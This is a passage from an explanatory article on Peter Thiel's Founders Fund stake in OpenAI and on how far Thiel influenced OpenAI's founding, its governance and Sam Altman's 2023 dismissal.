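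Thiel would also share the gain with the fund's limited partners, who would receive most of it. The gain is unrealized until the fund sells its shares.

Even a very good result at OpenAI would be small beside Founders Fund's best investment, Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The firm put about $600 million into SpaceX over nearly 20 years, for a stake worth more than $50 billion when the company went public in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Founders Fund's SpaceX stake is now worth over $50bn*). At the March 2026 price, the hypothetical OpenAI holding would have been worth about 2% as much as the SpaceX stake. A single buyer of the whole $300 million sale would have had about $6.3 billion, roughly an eighth of the SpaceX stake.

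## Has Thiel influenced OpenAI?

A stake in OpenAI can make Thiel money without giving him a say in what the company does. But he could have influenced it in other ways. The earliest would have been by shaping the ideas that led Altman to start it.

### Stagnation, hard tech and DeepMind

Thiel has long argued that technological progress has stalled in almost every field except computing. Keach Hagey argues in *The Optimist* that Altman absorbed this view and acted on it at Y Combinator. Altman steered the programme, then best known for internet startups, towards "hard tech" companies, which work in fields such as energy and biotechnology and may need years of research before they can sell anything.

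The new direction seems to have been Altman's own. Paul Graham handed Y Combinator over to him in February 2014. In *Sam Altman for President*, Graham (2014) wrote that the organisation needed to grow because there would be many more startups to fund, and that he was not the best person to expand it.

Hard tech is relevant because OpenAI began as a Y Combinator project. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". A month later, in an email offering the future lab a spare building in Mountain View, he mentioned that Thiel was by then "very involved" at Y Combinator. Altman and Thiel were therefore probably in regular contact while Altman was planning the lab.

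Hagey also points to DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in January 2014. Thiel was an early investor, and by her account he discussed the lab with Altman before Altman published a blog post, *AI*, that February. Altman wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think as broadly as a person, would be "the biggest development in technology ever" if it worked. He added that some private "or recently acquired" companies were making impressive progress, but that the good ones were very secretive. DeepMind fits that description, and an investor like Thiel would have been a natural source of information about it.

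However, the post mentions neither Thiel nor DeepMind. It opens with Altman telling a friend, who had asked him over lunch, that AI was the technology trend the friend was probably ignoring. The friend is unlikely to have been Thiel, who had already invested in DeepMind, and if it was Thiel, then Altman was the one recommending AI to him. Altman also thought that AI "likely won't work", and he was most interested in whether a machine could be creative or want things. He didn't suggest starting a lab or express any fear of Google.

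Altman expressed that fear fifteen months later, in the May 2015 email to Musk. He wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk already agreed. By his own account, he had fallen out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines. Two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

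The order of events fits Hagey's argument, but it is weak evidence that Thiel caused anything. Altman could have learned about DeepMind from the news of its sale, and he took more than a year to get from the blog post to a plan. There is no evidence that he would have acted differently without Thiel.

There is some evidence of that kind for Musk. In February 2023, Altman texted him, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you," according to court records quoted by Fortune (2026). Altman was trying to placate him and may have exaggerated. But Musk was OpenAI's largest early donor, and on the day of the launch he offered to phone any recruits who were wavering.

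The best case for Thiel's intellectual influence on OpenAI is indirect. He funded the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who has argued for two decades that AI smarter than people could kill everyone. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". If Altman meant it, Thiel helped pay for some of the ideas behind OpenAI and also for DeepMind, the rival OpenAI set out to beat. Thiel can't have planned this, and neither did Yudkowsky, who now wants to halt the kind of research OpenAI does.

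### Seats, votes and vetoes

OpenAI was founded as "a non-stock corporation", according to the founding certificate in its California charity registration (OpenAI, 2017), so it had no shareholders to elect its directors. In November 2015 Altman planned a board of himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The three would elect two outsiders by majority vote, and donors would have no vote. Thiel never became a director, and he doesn't seem to have had an informal role either. In April 2018 OpenAI was putting together an informal advisory board, and its only member so far was Gabe Newell.

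The capped-profit company let in investors but gave them little power. OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement that the nonprofit would keep control and that only a minority of its directors could hold a stake in the company. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. An investor on the board would therefore have been unable to vote on the decisions that mattered most to investors, including those about payouts.

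Founders Fund bought its profit units in 2023 under this structure. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, investors, employees and the nonprofit held stakes in a holding company, while a separate company wholly owned by the nonprofit controlled the business.

The Fletcher School points out that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 and still had no seat on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft got a non-voting observer only after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 without the investors' consent. Founders Fund had bought a much smaller stake second-hand, so it probably could not have negotiated better terms.

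OpenAI's shareholders can't elect its directors as they could at most companies, even after the October 2025 conversion. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The nonprofit keeps this power as long as it holds a special class of stock, which only its own board can decide to give up. Delaware's attorney general secured the same commitment, according to Delaware News (2025).

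After the conversion, the nonprofit had about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. The holders of the other 74% could not appoint a director even if they all agreed on a candidate.

The memorandum gives the nonprofit "sole" power to appoint directors but does not use that word for removals, which leaves open whether other shareholders could also remove one. Founders Fund probably owns well under 1% of OpenAI, so it would need many allies to do this, and the nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

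A small shareholder might have more leverage in court. Delaware law lets shareholders who together own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares sue if they think its directors are failing to balance profit against its stated purpose. At OpenAI's latest valuation, a 2% stake would be worth $25 billion. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so Founders Fund could probably bring such a case by itself after OpenAI goes public.

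No one from Founders Fund, including Thiel, was on the board that OpenAI announced in October 2025. The company's board has since gained a non-voting observer, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board at the same time, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Founders Fund is not reported to have an observer of its own or a veto. Its contracts with OpenAI are private and may include the right to receive financial information or buy more shares, which venture investors often ask for.

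Some investors have influenced OpenAI by attaching conditions to new money. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt if the company had not restructured, according to The Fletcher School, and SoftBank set a similar condition in 2025. There is no sign that Founders Fund helped set either condition, though it benefited when OpenAI removed the profit caps.

### The warning in November 2023

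Thiel had no formal power, but he could still advise Altman. The best-documented case is a private dinner in Los Angeles in mid-November 2023, which Hagey described in The Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* summarises that account.

Thiel worried about the influence of effective altruism at OpenAI. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and some prioritize the risk of catastrophe from AI. Thiel told Altman that he didn't understand how "Eliezer [Yudkowsky] has programmed half the people in your company".

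Altman was not alarmed. He pointed out that Musk, who had also warned about the dangers of AI, had left in 2018. He seems to have meant that OpenAI had already survived a fight with someone far more powerful than a group of worried employees.

The board dismissed Altman a few days later, on 17 November. Directors Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo made the decision. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave almost no details, to protect their sources.

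This can make Thiel look prophetic, because Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism and Sutskever was deeply worried about AI safety. But much of the evidence against Altman concerned how he ran the company. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had spent months collecting it and had documented cases in which Altman played employees against each other and bypassed safety procedures. He had also reportedly given the board incorrect information around the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and had not been open about the structure of the OpenAI Startup Fund. When Murati took her concerns to Altman, he brought human resources staff to their one-on-one meetings for weeks.

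Toner later said that the board had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). A director with no interest in effective altruism could object to finding out about the company's most important product that way.

The concerns about safety and candour overlapped, since some of the complaints were that Altman had misled people about safety. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated the dismissal for *The New Yorker* in 2026, using internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The Trichordist's *@RonanFarrow and @AndrewMarantz* summarises their article and reports that memos compiled by Sutskever alleged a pattern of misleading statements, particularly about safety and governance. Directors who feared a catastrophe from AI probably took such statements more seriously than others would have.

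Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey herself attributes the episode to power struggles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI #12*, arguing that Altman's allies were largely responsible for spreading a false story that blamed the dismissal on people worried about AI. Mowshowitz is worried about AI himself, so he isn't neutral, but the evidence that Sutskever and Murati collected mostly supports him.

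The reaction of OpenAI's staff is even harder to reconcile with Thiel's warning. If Yudkowsky had won over half of them, many should have welcomed Altman's dismissal, as Sutskever expected them to. Instead, most threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back. They had a financial reason to do so, because the dismissal endangered the share sale that OpenAI was arranging, so their revolt doesn't prove that they were unconcerned about safety. Still, Thiel seems to have been right that Altman was underestimating the danger to his position, but wrong about its source, which was Altman's board and two of his senior executives.

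The dinner shows that Thiel could speak bluntly to Altman, but Altman didn't take the advice. Xony's *Peter Thiel on Sam Altman*, a machine-written summary, says Thiel urged Altman to purge employees linked to effective altruism, but the words Hagey quotes contain no such demand.

Several leading safety researchers did leave OpenAI in 2024, including Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the team working on how to control more powerful future AI. Thiel may have been pleased, but there is no sign that he was involved. Sutskever had tried and failed to remove Altman as chief executive, and Leike complained that his team had to fight for computing power. Christiano's later appointment to the nonprofit's board would be hard to explain if Altman were following Thiel's advice.

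Altman returned within five days. The Decoder attributes his return to the threat of a mass departure, and both Murati and Sutskever signed the employees' letter demanding it. No report mentions Thiel or Founders Fund playing a part, though the firm owned a stake in OpenAI and had a financial interest in keeping the company together.

### Public statements and a new partner

Altman has continued to speak well of Thiel in public. In July 2025 he reportedly called Thiel "one of the most brilliant people" he knew and rejected the media's picture of him as a "dark lord", though the source is again Xony, so the wording may not be exact. In 2026 he credited Thiel with investing lessons.

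Their public statements about AI risk have less in common. Altman usually accepts that the worries are reasonable and then explains why he is hopeful. He did this in July 2025, when the comedian Theo Von asked him whether AI development should slow down (Fortune, 2025). That October he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried less about an AI deliberately taking over than about one that changes people's minds by accident (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler).

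Thiel is more worried about the people who want to stop AI. He argued against rationalism on Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, in February 2024. The Washington Post reported that in private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he said this century's Antichrist would be someone who wants to halt science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example. Altman has said nothing comparable, and he credits Yudkowsky with a part in OpenAI's creation.

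In July 2026 Founders Fund hired Ryan Beiermeister, a former OpenAI vice president, as a partner. Founders Fund says on its website that she led AI safety work at OpenAI and had earlier worked at Meta and at Thiel's company Palantir. She left OpenAI in February 2026 after almost two years. CFi.CN's *OpenAI前高管加盟Founders Fund 看好AI国防投资* (2026) attributes her departure to her opposition to a planned feature, which OpenAI later dropped.

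Shortly before the announcement, Beiermeister had appeared with Altman on Founders Fund's YouTube show, in which technology founders play Mafia, a party game about spotting liars. Founders Fund said that her hiring had nothing to do with the game. The firm more likely hired her because she had known Trae Stephens, one of its partners, for more than ten years, since they both worked at Palantir in its early days. Her move gives Founders Fund someone who knows OpenAI well from the inside, but no influence there, especially if she left over a disagreement.

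The evidence for a close alliance between Thiel and Altman includes fourteen years of dealings in which each man has helped the other make money and has defended or praised him in public. Thiel could also tell Altman directly that he was misjudging his own company. Private advice seldom leaves a record, so there may have been much more of it than Hagey could report.

The argument that the friendship had little effect on decisions rests on what the two men did. Altman brushed off the one specific warning from Thiel that we know about, which concerned people worried about safety. Founders Fund passed up the share sale that followed. In 2026, little more than two years after the warning, the firm helped lead a funding round for Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees with similar worries had founded in 2021.
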